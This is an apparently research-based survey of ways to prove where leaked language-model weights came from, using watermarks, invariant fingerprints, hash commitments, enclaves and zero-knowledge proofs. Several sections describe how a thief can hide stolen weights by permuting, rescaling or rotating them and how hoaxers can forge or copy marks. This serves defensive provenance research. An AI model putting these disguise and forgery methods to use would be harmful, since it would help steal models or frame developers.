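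In their solution, the owner submits the original, an identity and a key to a trusted party, which signs all three together. The owner then embeds the signature as part of the mark, and the detector accepts the mark only if the signature is valid. To prove the scheme secure, they suppose that a successful attack exists and run it on a random file. The attack's output must include a valid signature that the trusted party never issued, so the attack would also forge signatures, which a secure signature scheme rules out.

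The proof assumes that the rival can't ask for signatures, but the trusted party has to serve anyone with a work to register and can't tell honest authors from forgers. A rival could submit one fake original after another until a signature came back whose mark happened to be in the disputed file. This is the same search as before, except that each try goes through the trusted party. Adelsbach and colleagues suggest that the trusted party keep a database and refuse to sign anything similar to an earlier work. Charging a small fee for each signature would also discourage a rival from making a billion tries.

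Earlier researchers doubted that any construction could be secure regardless of the underlying detector. Li and Chang (2004), in *On the Possibility of Non-invertible Watermarking Schemes*, replied that this doubt depends on high false positive rates, such as $2^{-10}$. They proved that a scheme without a trusted party can be secure if false positives are rare enough. In their scheme, the owner uses a cryptographic random-number generator to expand a secret $m$-bit seed into a sequence $W$ of $n$ signs, each $+1$ or $-1$. For a file $I$ of $n$ numbers with a typical size of 1, the owner releases $I + W/100$. The blind detector multiplies each number in the file by the matching sign in $W$ and adds the products. It accepts if the sum is at least $n/200$, half the expected value for a marked file.

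The proof shows that a successful attacker could be used to test whether a sequence of signs is random. The test embeds signs of unknown origin in a random file and gives the file to the attacker. If the signs came from the generator, the file contains a valid mark, and the attacker will find one often enough to notice. If the signs were truly random, the file almost certainly contains no valid mark to find. The attacker's success rate would therefore distinguish the generator's signs from random ones, which should be impossible if the generator is secure.

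The argument works only if a random file is unlikely to match any of the $2^m$ possible seeds. Li and Chang set $m = \sqrt{n}$ and show that this holds when $n$ is large enough. With their parameters, each seed matches by accident with probability at most about $e^{-n/80{,}000}$. Summed over all $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ seeds, this bound is useful only when $n$ exceeds about 3 billion. Many language models are larger than that, but ordinary photographs are far smaller, so the theorem suits model weights better than the images it was written for. If the seed length is fixed at 256 bits, a file of about 21 million numbers is enough to bring the chance of any accidental match below $2^{-128}$.

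Li and Chang's proof requires valid marks to be rare among all possible patterns, but high-performance methods usually need to pack them densely to keep distortion low. Those methods also tend to derive the mark from the original insecurely, so Li and Chang leave open whether the proof can cover them. To keep the seed private during a dispute, they suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without revealing it.

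The theorem also doesn't stop a rival from adding their own valid mark to a leaked file and uploading the result. Ratakonda and colleagues answer that an owner should hold a copy in which nobody else can show a mark. The real owner has such a copy, but the rival doesn't, because every copy the rival has still contains the owner's mark. This works only if the owner's mark survives. In audio it often doesn't, and *Yours or Mine?* (2025) reports replacing the original mark with a new one nearly 100% of the time.

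In *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works*, Adelsbach and Sadeghi (2003) point out that earlier procedures for resolving ownership disputes did not guarantee that the winner had made the work. If a laboratory stays silent about leaked weights, for example, a false claimant might face no opposition. Adelsbach and Sadeghi define the rightful author as whoever created the earliest similar work, so identifying the author requires establishing which similar work was created first.

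### Copying a genuine mark onto something else

A hoaxer wants to attach a real company's mark to a file the company didn't make. *Watermark copy attack* (Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel, 2000) shows how to do this with images. The attacker filters a marked image to estimate the mark, adapts the estimate to another image and inserts it there. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the marking works. The attack was very effective against both commercial and non-commercial schemes.

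Newer attacks need as little as one marked image. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to score clean images higher than images with artificial waves, lines and noise added. They then adjusted a single marked image to raise its score, and treated whatever this removed as the mark. When they added these stolen marks to new images, the share of bits read correctly was 100% for CIN, 83% for MBRS and Video Seal, and 61% for TrustMark, compared with 50% for guessing. MBRS hides 256 bits, so 83% is more than ten standard deviations above chance.

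They suggest that TrustMark's embedder and decoder protected it because both depend heavily on the picture. Dong, Li and Wang (2026) measured this more directly in *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking*. They averaged the exact changes that a scheme made to 100 images, added the average to unrelated images and checked how much of the message survived. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect transfer, CIN scored 1.00, VINE 0.99 and MBRS 0.98, but HiDDeN scored 0.28 and RivaGAN 0.08. When they removed the parts of HiDDeN and RivaGAN that tie the mark to the image, transfer rose sharply.

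The researchers also built a defence, CoverLock, which scrambles the message with a code computed from the picture's content, so a mark copied to another picture decodes to nonsense. Average forgery success fell below 0.25% for each attack they tried, but the share of bits read correctly after ordinary processing also fell, by three to five percentage points. They have not yet tested CoverLock against attackers who target the content code.

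Marks built into an image generator can also be forged. Some are hidden in the random noise the generator starts from, and nobody can detect them without the key. But anyone with a similar generator can run it backwards on one marked picture, recover the approximate noise and use it to make a new picture. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, found that an earlier defence, SemBind, still accepted up to 46.2% of such forgeries, and up to 55.0% when the forger imprinted the noise on an existing photograph. Their own scheme also hides a summary of the picture's content in the noise, so a forgery carries a valid mark but the wrong summary. The scheme accepted at most 1.8% of the new pictures and none of the altered photographs, while accepting at least 99% of genuine images. It also reports the mismatch as an attempted forgery, which would help a company facing a hoax.

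The same problem exists in audio, where *VoxWatermark* (2026) notes that forged marks can frame innocent users. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) describes a fake-voice detector that learned to treat a watermark as a sign of a fake, because the fakes in its training data were watermarked. Adding the watermark to a real person's voice made the detector label it fake. A detector trained on unmarked audio did not have this weakness.

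### Framing a developer with its own mark

A hoaxer could move a laboratory's mark onto unrelated weights if the mark is an additive pattern, because the pattern does not depend on the model that carries it. Anyone who knows $\varepsilon k$ can add it to another model with the same layout, and that model will get the same blind score as the real one. The hoaxer might learn the pattern from a court case, or by subtracting an unmarked copy from a marked one.

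Two copies with different per-copy marks are also enough. Subtracting one from the other leaves $\varepsilon(k_1 - k_2)$. Adding this difference to an unrelated model with a hundred million weights gives the first recipient's mark its full score of 50. It also gives the second recipient's mark a score of about $-50$, so a developer who checked both marks would detect the trick.

With a single marked copy, the filtering that works on images probably fails, because weights look like noise and have no smooth picture underneath. But the hoaxer doesn't have to isolate the mark. They can mix a small share $b$ of the marked weights into an unrelated model $u$:

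$$u' = u + b\,w'$$

For small $b$, the blind score is about $b$ times the genuine score. With a hundred million weights, the hoaxer needs a $b$ of about 27% to reach a score of 13, and by the earlier approximation this raises the unrelated model's loss by roughly 2,900 times as much as the mark itself would. With a hundred billion weights, the genuine score is about 1,580, so a $b$ of 0.8% is enough, and the increase in loss is less than three times what the mark would cause. A threshold that protects well against invented keys is therefore far too low to protect a very large model against copying.

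Setting the threshold at half the expected score, as Li and Chang do, raises the necessary share to about 58% and the damage to some 13,000 times what the mark causes, which would probably ruin the model. But the test would then also miss a real merge in which only a third of the weights came from the stolen model.

Using a different key for every model limits what a hoaxer can gain. Someone who has only the laboratory's published models can copy only those models' marks, which are not evidence that a secret model has leaked. To copy the secret model's mark, the hoaxer needs its weights or its key. If that mark turns up in unrelated files, the weights or the key has leaked, even though the files are fake.

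The image defences bind a mark to the image's content. Doing the same for a model would require a summary of the weights that survives fine-tuning. The trusted signatures don't fully solve the problem either. Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith proved that they prevent copying when the hoaxer has to present the second file as the original, because the signature covers only the first file. But a hoaxer who wants to frame a laboratory can let the laboratory test the files against its own original, which has a genuine signature.

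The laboratory should therefore also check that the suspect weights are close to its original, as Christ and colleagues' test does. A model with a little of the laboratory's weights mixed in would fail this check, because it is almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. If the weights are still in their original order, this comparison can identify the model without a mark, and the laboratory needs the mark only to work out which copy leaked.

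## How model weights differ from images and sound

Rearranging the pixels in a photograph or the samples in a recording changes the picture or the sound. But anyone who has a model's weights can reorder, rescale and mix them in an enormous number of ways without changing what the model does. A test that compares two weight files number by number can therefore miss a copy that behaves exactly like the original.

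Image marks have a milder version of this problem. In *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking*, Fernandez, Souček and colleagues (2025) rotated marked images by 30 degrees. The TrustMark detector read the mark from the wrong places, and the share of bits it read correctly fell from 100% to 50%, no better than guessing. Estimating and reversing the rotation restored accuracy to 99%. Cropping was harder to repair because part of the mark was gone. Realignment raised TrustMark's accuracy to 92%, but another method, MBRS, reached only 57%.

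An informed detector can work out the distortion by matching features in the original picture and the distorted copy, while a blind one needs an extra pattern that the embedder added for this purpose. Either detector has to find only eight numbers, which are enough to describe any combination of rotation, cropping and change of perspective.

### Changes that leave the outputs the same

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the "residual stream". A layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the unembedding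 matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

The feed-forward block consists of thousands of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function and adds the result back through its output weights. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, someone can reorder the units without changing the block's output, as long as each unit's input and output weights move together. A block with 4,096 units has about $10^{13{,}019}$ possible orders, and each layer can have a different order. The parallel parts of an attention block, called heads, can swap places too.

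Paired weights can also change size without affecting the output. For example, if a unit's function only replaces negative numbers with zero, halving its output weights cancels the effect of doubling its input weights. The same method works on the scales in a model's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers in the stream to a manageable size. In *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) multiplied each of these scales by a random factor between a tenth and ten, and divided the matching weights in the next layer by the same factor.

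Attention allows larger changes. A head decides how much token $x$ should draw on token $y$ by turning one into a "query" and the other into a "key" and multiplying them, which gives the score $x W_Q W_K^{\top} y^{\top}$. A thief can pick an invertible matrix $C$, replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q C$ and replace $W_K$ with $W_K (C^{-1})^{\top}$. The two changes cancel:

$$x\,W_Q C\,C^{-1} W_K^{\top}\,y^{\top} = x\,W_Q W_K^{\top}\,y^{\top}$$

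In most current models, this change works only for some invertible $C$, because the models use rotary position encoding, which turns each pair of coordinates in a query or key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score becomes $x W_Q R W_K^{\top} y^{\top}$, where the rotation $R$ depends on how far apart the tokens are, and $C$ cancels only if it commutes with every such $R$. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists the change as possible for any invertible $C$, even though the Llama models tested in that paper use rotary position encoding. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, apart from reordering heads, the only changes to queries and keys that preserve the model's output are those that rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 128 coordinates, that leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.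 No rotation comes between the other two matrices in the head, which carry the information itself, so any invertible change still works there.

The most thorough disguise is to rotate the whole residual stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that this leaves the outputs unchanged for any rotation matrix $Q$. The embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream are multiplied by $Q$, and every matrix that reads from it is multiplied by the reverse rotation, $Q^{\top}$. Between blocks, a step called RMSNorm divides the stream by its length, which a rotation doesn't change:

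$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xQ)\,Q^{\top} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$$

Some older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average. A rotation would disturb that step, so Ashkboos and colleagues first move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. In a model whose stream is 4,096 numbers wide, specifying $Q$ takes about 8.4 million angles, whereas specifying the distortion of a picture takes eight numbers. Each weight in the rotated file combines thousands of the original weights.

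A rotated file doesn't prove bad intent, because rotation also has legitimate uses. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate models so they can shrink them with little loss of performance, and *QuaRot* (2024) rotates them to improve 4-bit quantization.

In practice, the outputs match only up to rounding. *SELF* (2025) reports that a reordering that greatly altered the query and key weights changed the model's raw scores by about 0.00008. But the earlier mark of random signs, which gave a blind score of 50 on a hundred million weights, scores around zero after a reordering because the signs in the watermark's key no longer line up with the shifts in the weights. Having the original weights doesn't help by itself, because subtracting them from the reordered file leaves differences between mismatched weights, which are typically about 280 times as large as the mark.

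### Rearrangements as per-copy marks

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues used these changes to mark copies of a model. Each recipient gets the same model with its parts in a different order or at different scales. In one of their examples, the developer chooses one of 16 reorderings for each of two blocks in each of 32 layers, encoding 256 bits in total. In their experiments on Llama, the marks survived fine-tuning and the removal of half the weights without error.

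Marking a model by rearranging its weights does not change its outputs apart from rounding errors, but a recipient who knows the method can rearrange them again with equally little effect. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the developer could then show only that the file is an unauthorised copy, not who leaked it. The marks do make simple collusion harder, because averaging two differently ordered copies blends unrelated units and would probably wreck the model unless the colluders match the units first.

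### Lining the weights up again

A very small network shows both the problem and the remedy. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and two hidden units that replace negative sums with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,3a + b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,-a + 2b), \qquad y = 2h_1 + h_2$$

Swapping the two units gives a different file:

| File | First unit (two input weights, one output weight) | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
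| Original | 3, 1, 2 | −1, 2, 1 |
| Swapped | −1, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |

With $a = b = 1$, the units in the original produce 4 and 1, so the output is $2 \times 4 + 1 = 9$. In the swapped file they produce 1 and 4, and the output is $1 + 2 \times 4 = 9$. The outputs also agree for every other input.

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two lists of weights. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Multiplying the two files position by position and adding the products gives 2. Dividing that by 20, the sum of the squared weights in each file, gives a similarity of 0.1, so the files look almost unrelated. If the verifier instead pairs the first unit of one file with the second unit of the other, the products add up to 20 and the similarity is 1.

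Real models have too many units for anyone to try every order, but standard algorithms for assignment problems find the best pairing directly. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) developed ways to match units to merge models. *AWM* (Zeng, 2026) uses matching to identify related models, and got all 150 test pairs of models right. Missing units cause less trouble than missing pixels, because the remaining units still have partners. A thief can also add hidden units that do nothing, which leaves some units without a partner.

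Rotations need another method, because no single number in the rotated stream corresponds to a single number in the original. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, use the tokens as landmarks. Both models have an embedding for a common word such as "take", so a verifier can calculate the rotation that best carries one model's embeddings onto the other's. If nobody has rearranged the stream, or someone has only reordered it, this rotation will be close to a plain reordering. Zhang and Goldstein measure how close with a score $c$, which is at most $n$, the width of the stream. They put the chance that unrelated models would score this high at no more than about

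$$n!\;e^{-c^2/2}$$

The factor $n!$ corrects for the verifier having picked the best of $n!$ possible orders. Without it, the search for a match would inflate the evidence, just as a rival inflates it by trying many keys. For a model 896 numbers wide, $c$ must exceed about 102 to count as evidence.

A random rotation defeats this calculation, since the method finds a best-fitting rotation for any two models, related or not. The verifier would have to check whether the same rotation also lines up the matrices inside the layers. Zhang and Goldstein concede that some combinations of changes might escape their method. They also report that disguise inside the layers is extremely rare in practice, and that no model in LeaFBench, a standard set for testing such methods, had any.

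### Quantities that rearrangement cannot change

Matching requires at least part of the original. Another approach is to compute an invariant, a quantity that stays the same however someone arranges the weights. In the small network, one invariant for each input is the sum, over the units, of the unit's weight for that input times its output weight. This sum is $3 \times 2 + (-1) \times 1 = 5$ for $a$ and $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 4$ for $b$. Swapping the units leaves both totals the same, and so does doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weight.

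HuRef applies this idea to transformers. Zeng and colleagues compute three tables for each layer they use:

$$M_a = \hat X W_Q W_K^{\top} \hat X^{\top}, \qquad M_b = \hat X W_V W_O \hat X^{\top}, \qquad M_f = \hat X W_1 W_2 \hat X^{\top}$$

Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the remaining attention matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the input and output weights of the hidden units, and $\hat X$ contains the embeddings of 4,096 tokens. In $M_a$, the matrix $C$ cancels just as it does inside the model. If someone reorders the stream with a matrix $P$, $\hat X$ becomes $\hat X P$ and $W_Q$ becomes $P^{-1} W_Q$, so $P$ cancels too. Each table has one entry for every pair of tokens, and changing the numbers that represent a token does not change which token it is. Zeng and colleagues chose the rarest tokens in a standard collection of text because later training changes their embeddings least.

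Zeng and colleagues compared tables from the last two layers of LLaMA-7B with those of other models. Most models derived from LLaMA-7B had a cosine similarity to it above 99%. Chinese-LLaMA, which was trained further on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, scored 94%, and BiLLa, another model extended to a new language, scored 83%. Four separately trained models of the same design scored at most 3.2%. In a wider comparison of 24 models that Zeng and colleagues describe as independently trained, most pairs had a similarity close to zero, but OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, two sizes of one company's model, reached 46%. A threshold set by comparing models from different companies might therefore be too low for comparing two models from the same company.

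HuRef's mistake about rotary encoding does no harm here, because a quantity unchanged by every invertible $C$ is also unchanged by the smaller set that preserves the model's outputs. Leaving out the normalisation scales is more serious, because a thief who rescales them and adjusts the next layer to match changes HuRef's tables without changing the outputs. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) solves this by first multiplying the scales into the neighbouring matrices. All the function-preserving changes Ritch tried moved a model by less than 0.000005 on a distance scale from 0 to about 1.57.

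*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several methods on reordered copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Direct comparison of the weights performed badly, while HuRef's invariants stayed stable. A developer can also hide a mark in such invariants, as *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes. But if the developer marks each recipient's copy by rearranging its weights, invariants can't be used to identify who leaked a copy, because they are the same for every copy.

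### Training, merging and distillation

Attacking an image's watermark usually lowers the image's quality, so an attacker who will accept only limited damage can make only limited changes. Further training, however, can change model weights a lot while making the model more useful. The earlier calculation limited how much the attacker could increase the loss, so it is of little use for a thief whose changes reduce the loss.

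Deliberately moving weights away from those of the base model is harder. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the data used to train Alpaca, one of its descendants, with an added penalty for staying similar to the base model. Ordinary Alpaca averaged 62.5 on a set of benchmarks. The average was 40 when the penalty had reduced the cosine similarity of the weights to 97%, and at 87% the model was close to guessing. This was one short fine-tuning run, so a thief with much more data and computing power might do better.

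Legitimate development can change a model's weights so much that a test fails to link them to their source. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then training the smaller model at length on the outputs of larger ones. Ritch's distance between the two is 1.565, almost the maximum, so they appear unrelated by that test. Zhang and Goldstein's method does detect the connection. A negative result from one weight test therefore doesn't show that a leaked model is original.

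Training can also restore evidence of a model's origin. Zhang and Goldstein deleted all the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave it a different vocabulary and trained it again. After 1.6 billion tokens, the new embeddings showed no significant match with the old ones. After 4.8 billion, the method correctly matched all 896 dimensions. The new embeddings had to work with the model's remaining layers, so training pushed them back towards the old arrangement.

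A weight file can combine several models or contain parts of one model more than once. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers, which its makers assembled from the 32 layers of Mistral-7B by taking the first 24 and then the last 24. Zhang and Goldstein recovered that layout from the weights alone. When Ritch blended two versions of Qwen3-1.7B in equal parts, the result was at about the same distance from each, roughly 0.14. A merged model's weights may not come from a single developer, so a verifier should report which parts match and how closely.

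Distillation trains a new model on an old model's outputs without copying its weights. Ritch says that comparing weights cannot detect distillation alone, and that comparing outputs cannot distinguish distillation from inherited weights. Distillation and inherited weights often occur together. DeepSeek made its "Distill-Qwen" models by training Qwen's weights on text from its own R1 model. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a model of that name among the relatives of Qwen2.5, which is correct for the weights, although the training text came from R1.

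When a leak is suspected, a weight test is right not to flag a distilled model, because distillation uses another model's outputs and nobody has stolen its weights. A hoaxer could train an open model on a famous laboratory's outputs and upload it as that laboratory's secret model, and the fake may sound convincing to everyone who talks to it.

### Size, history and separate starting points

Models also contain far more numbers than images do, which makes a verifier's job easier. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image contains about 786,000 numbers, while a 7-billion-parameter model has nearly 9,000 times as many. The score of an additive mark grows with the square root of that count, so once the verifier has lined up the weights, a mark of the same relative strength scores about 94 times as high.

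Two photographers standing in the same spot will take very similar pictures, but two training runs on the same data produce dissimilar weights if they start from different random numbers. Zeng and colleagues trained four 350-million-parameter models that were identical except for their random seeds, and the models' invariants were 2.1% to 2.4% similar. Zhang and Goldstein trained models from two seeds on each of two datasets. Models with the same seed matched clearly even when their data differed, while models with different seeds showed no significant match even when trained on the same data.

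The proposed explanation is that rotating the residual stream doesn't change the loss. The slope of the loss in that direction is therefore zero, and plain gradient descent never moves the weights that way, so the arrangement from a model's random start persists. Adam, the most widely used training algorithm, doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the match survived even in models trained on trillions more tokens.

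Independently trained models can still share some structure. Ainsworth and colleagues matched two independently trained image classifiers closely enough to blend them without losing performance. Tests also differ on whether models with the same initial weights are related. Ritch compared two versions of the open model Pythia-410M, which began with the same weights and trained on nearly identical data. The distance between them was 0 at the start, 1.46 after 4,000 steps and 1.55 at the end. Ritch's test would classify the finished models as almost unrelated, while Zhang and Goldstein count any two models with the same initial weights as related. A company that reuses a seed should know how its test treats such models.

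A developer can keep a series of checkpoints from training, whereas a photographer may keep just the original negative. The series is useful because a model leaked early in training may not closely resemble the finished one. In another 350-million-parameter run by Zeng and colleagues, checkpoints from steps 10,000 and 60,000 had a similarity of only 56%, against 94% for steps 310,000 and 360,000. Ritch found that in Pythia-410M, the squared distance to the final model varied almost linearly with the amount of training left. A developer could use a curve like this to estimate when someone copied the leaked file.

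Finally, a verifier can run a model as well as inspect it. Function-preserving changes can't defeat a test of behaviour, because they don't change behaviour, and distillation can't defeat a test of weights, so using both tests makes up for some of the weaknesses of each. Behaviour is still poor evidence for distinguishing between models from the same company. Ritch found that PhyloLM, which compares generated text, rates unrelated models from the same laboratory as more similar than models from different laboratories.

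### Media assumptions applied to weights

| Assumption from images and sound | Does it hold for weights? | Consequence for a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Every number has a fixed place | No, though tokens can serve as landmarks | Match the weights first, or compare invariants |
| A few numbers describe any misalignment | No, a rotation can involve millions | Realignment usually needs part of the original |
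| Changing most of the file changes the content | No | A recipient can erase a mark made by rearrangement for free |
| Heavy alteration makes the copy less valuable | Often not, because training can improve it | A limit on lost quality doesn't limit how far the weights move |
| A copy comes from one original | Not for merged models | Report which parts match |
| An imitation contains some of the original file | Not for distilled models | Similar behaviour doesn't prove that weights leaked |
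| Space for a mark is scarce | No, there are billions of weights | Marks can be much fainter |
| Separate works may look alike by chance | Rarely, if the random seeds differ | Comparison can work without a mark, but needs checking on models from the same company |
| The owner has a version that the copier lacks | Yes, often with many checkpoints | The developer can estimate when someone took the copy |
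| The verifier can only examine the file | No, the model also runs | Behaviour gives a separate check that rearrangement can't affect |

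## What dated records and confidential comparison can prove

A developer can prepare for a leak by publishing a hash of its model's weights in a place that fixes the date, such as a public ledger. This requires no change to the model. If files with the same hash later appear online, they are byte for byte the files the developer hashed. With SHA-256, the usual hash function, finding two different files with the same hash would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, so a match is not realistically a coincidence or a forgery.

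A frontier model fills many files, and a leak may contain only some of them. With a hash tree, the developer can commit to all the files in one value and still check each file separately. For four files with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the developer computes

$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad \mathrm{root} = H(h_{12}, h_{34})$$

and publishes only the root. Suppose the third file leaks. The developer supplies $h_4$ and $h_{12}$, and anyone can hash the leaked file, combine the result with those two values and see whether it gives the published root. For 1,024 files the developer has to supply ten hashes, or 320 bytes, which reveal practically nothing about the other files. One tree can also cover every checkpoint of a training run.

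Both checks fail once someone quantizes or fine-tunes the weights. If the leaker quantized them with a public tool and standard settings, the developer can run the same tool on the original weights and may get identical files. Fine-tuning is much harder to reproduce because the developer doesn't know what data the leaker used.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a hash that changes gradually. The method compares a list of numbers that characterises the model with many random directions and records one bit for each. Two lists with a cosine similarity of 94%, like the invariants of LLaMA-7B and Chinese-LLaMA, would differ in about 11% of the bits, while unrelated lists differ in about half. The owner can also prove, without revealing its private weights, that it computed the hash from them. Committing to such a hash would be safer than publishing it, because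 a hoaxer who knew the bits and the directions could try to train a model that matches.

### Signed models and secret ones

Companies already sign some of the models they publish. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can detect an altered file. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the model hubs run by NVIDIA and Google's Kaggle have integrated the standard. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, sets out similar aims.

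These signatures protect downloaders against tampered copies of a model, but they help less with a leak. The signature is a separate file that a thief can leave out, so unsigned weights may still be genuine. But if the developer signs its internal checkpoints and the thief uploads the signature too, anyone can confirm the weights' origin without the developer's help. The developer could then deny that the weights are its own only by claiming that someone had misused its signing key.

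No frontier developer appears to publish commitments to weights that it has not released. The Californian and European duties to report incidents begin only after something has gone wrong, so they don't create an earlier record. American government reviews might create one. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review during which submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs. The rules are not public, but if the reviewers hash what they receive, the government has a dated record of a secret model.

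*Safety cases we can check together*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have developers publish a hash of every model version they deploy and place an identical copy of each in escrow, to be opened on a schedule fixed in advance. This would cover deployed models, but not a checkpoint that leaks before deployment.

### What a date proves

Dated records are a good defence against a forged original, which a rival makes by subtracting a made-up mark from the weights. The rival can do this only after obtaining the weights. If the owner committed to the true original and the key before anyone else had the model, the rival's commitment will be later and a judge can reject it. Dates also stop rivals from fitting keys to the weights, because a key that a rival fixed before seeing the model can match only by chance.

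If the rules are careless, a rival could commit to a billion random keys under a single hash tree root, wait for a leak, and reveal only the key that fits best. The root hides the other keys. If the test accepts a score of 6, which occurs by chance about once in a billion tries, the rival has a 63% chance of success. The judge might notice that checking the key against the root takes 30 hashes, enough for a tree of a billion entries. A simpler safeguard is to allow each claimant one key per model, or to require a score of 13, which a billion random keys would almost certainly fail to reach.

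The commitment should also include the developer's name and a secret random number. Otherwise a rival can publish the same hash as their own and, once the files leak, produce files that match it. But with a secret number, outsiders can't check a leak without the developer's help. A plain hash would let them check it themselves, but it would also let a thief prove to buyers that stolen weights are genuine. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to include the secret number, even though this also lets it decline to confirm a leak later.

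A dated record proves that someone had a file at a certain time, not that they made it. An employee who copies a model before the company has registered it can register it first and appear to be the owner. Registering the model at the start of training and at every checkpoint makes this harder, since a thief who takes the weights from step 50,000 usually has no record of step 10,000. Even accurate dates don't rule out every false claim, because a dishonest developer can register evidence that will match models other people train later.

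### Comparing models in private

If someone has altered the leaked weights, the developer can give its original weights in confidence to a trusted examiner, like the authority that Shang and colleagues propose. The examiner checks the original against the developer's earlier commitment, then aligns it with the leaked weights and measures how similar the two are. The examiner should also compare the leaked weights with models the developer has published, in case a hoaxer started from one of those. Only the conclusion, the similarity threshold and the error rate need to be public.

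A secure enclave can remove much of the need to trust the examiner. It is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The processor signs a statement of which program ran and on what data, a process called remote attestation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which a developer loads a confidential model into an enclave, which runs an agreed test and publishes the result with hashes of the model and the test. The design is for safety benchmarks, but the test could instead compare the model with leaked weights.

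Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 chips that signs records of fine-tuning, quantization and evaluation. Such a record could connect a secret original to its quantized version, which no ordinary hash can do. Producing the records added less than 11% to the time common operations took in the same secure setup. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the secure setup itself adds under 7% overhead when running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one.

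*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enclaves as better suited to limited checks on a single graphics processor than to certifying a whole frontier training run, because support for multiple processors was still incomplete. This limitation matters little for comparing weights, since the enclave doesn't have to run the model and can load and compare one layer at a time.

The comparison still depends on trusting the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that Intel and NVIDIA built their chips correctly, and do not consider attackers who physically tamper with the machine. A laboratory that wants to deny a leak could tamper with a machine it owns, so someone else should host the comparison. The enclave should also give only a coarse answer about one fixed set of files. If it returned exact scores for any file submitted, an outsider could submit many slightly different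 versions and gradually learn the original weights.

Even perfect hardware can't verify that the developer has supplied the right original. A developer could load an unrelated model and get a truthful certificate that it doesn't match the leaked one. An earlier commitment helps only if the developer didn't commit to a decoy. Signed answers allow a check if customers have used the model. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), an enclave hashes the weights once at startup and ties every signed answer to that hash. A company that served its model this way would have to submit the same weights for comparison. This check doesn't work for a model that has never served anyone, because there are no signed answers to compare against.

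### Proving a mark without revealing the key

Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, use a zero-knowledge proof so that the owner of a watermark doesn't have to show a judge the key. The suspect model is public, as leaked weights are. The owner keeps secret a set of trigger inputs, a 32-bit mark and a matrix that converts the model's internal activity into bits. The proof shows that the following calculation, done with those secrets, gives the right answer:

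1. Feed the trigger inputs through the model as far as the marked layer.
2. Average the activity there and multiply it by the secret matrix.
3. Turn each result into a 0 or a 1, and count how many bits differ from the mark.
4. Accept if the share of wrong bits is below the limit.

Sheybani and colleagues tested this on two small image classifiers. In the larger test, on a network with about 670,000 weights, the owner took 45 seconds to produce the proof and a verifier took 29 milliseconds to check it. The proof was 127 bytes, but each verifier also needed a 16-megabyte key.

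Confidential watermark proofs assume that the owner follows the protocol honestly, which is a serious limitation in an ownership dispute. The proof shows that someone knows a working key, but a rival can make such a key after seeing the weights. Because the key stays secret, nobody can inspect it for signs that it was fitted to the weights. The proof would also have to show that the key matches a commitment made before the leak, or that a one-way function generated it.

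Later work has moved towards language models but has not yet proved a mark in a large one. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) suggests that ZKROWNN's components could scale to large language models. Xu and colleagues note that HuRef, the method based on invariants, also uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify its fingerprints.

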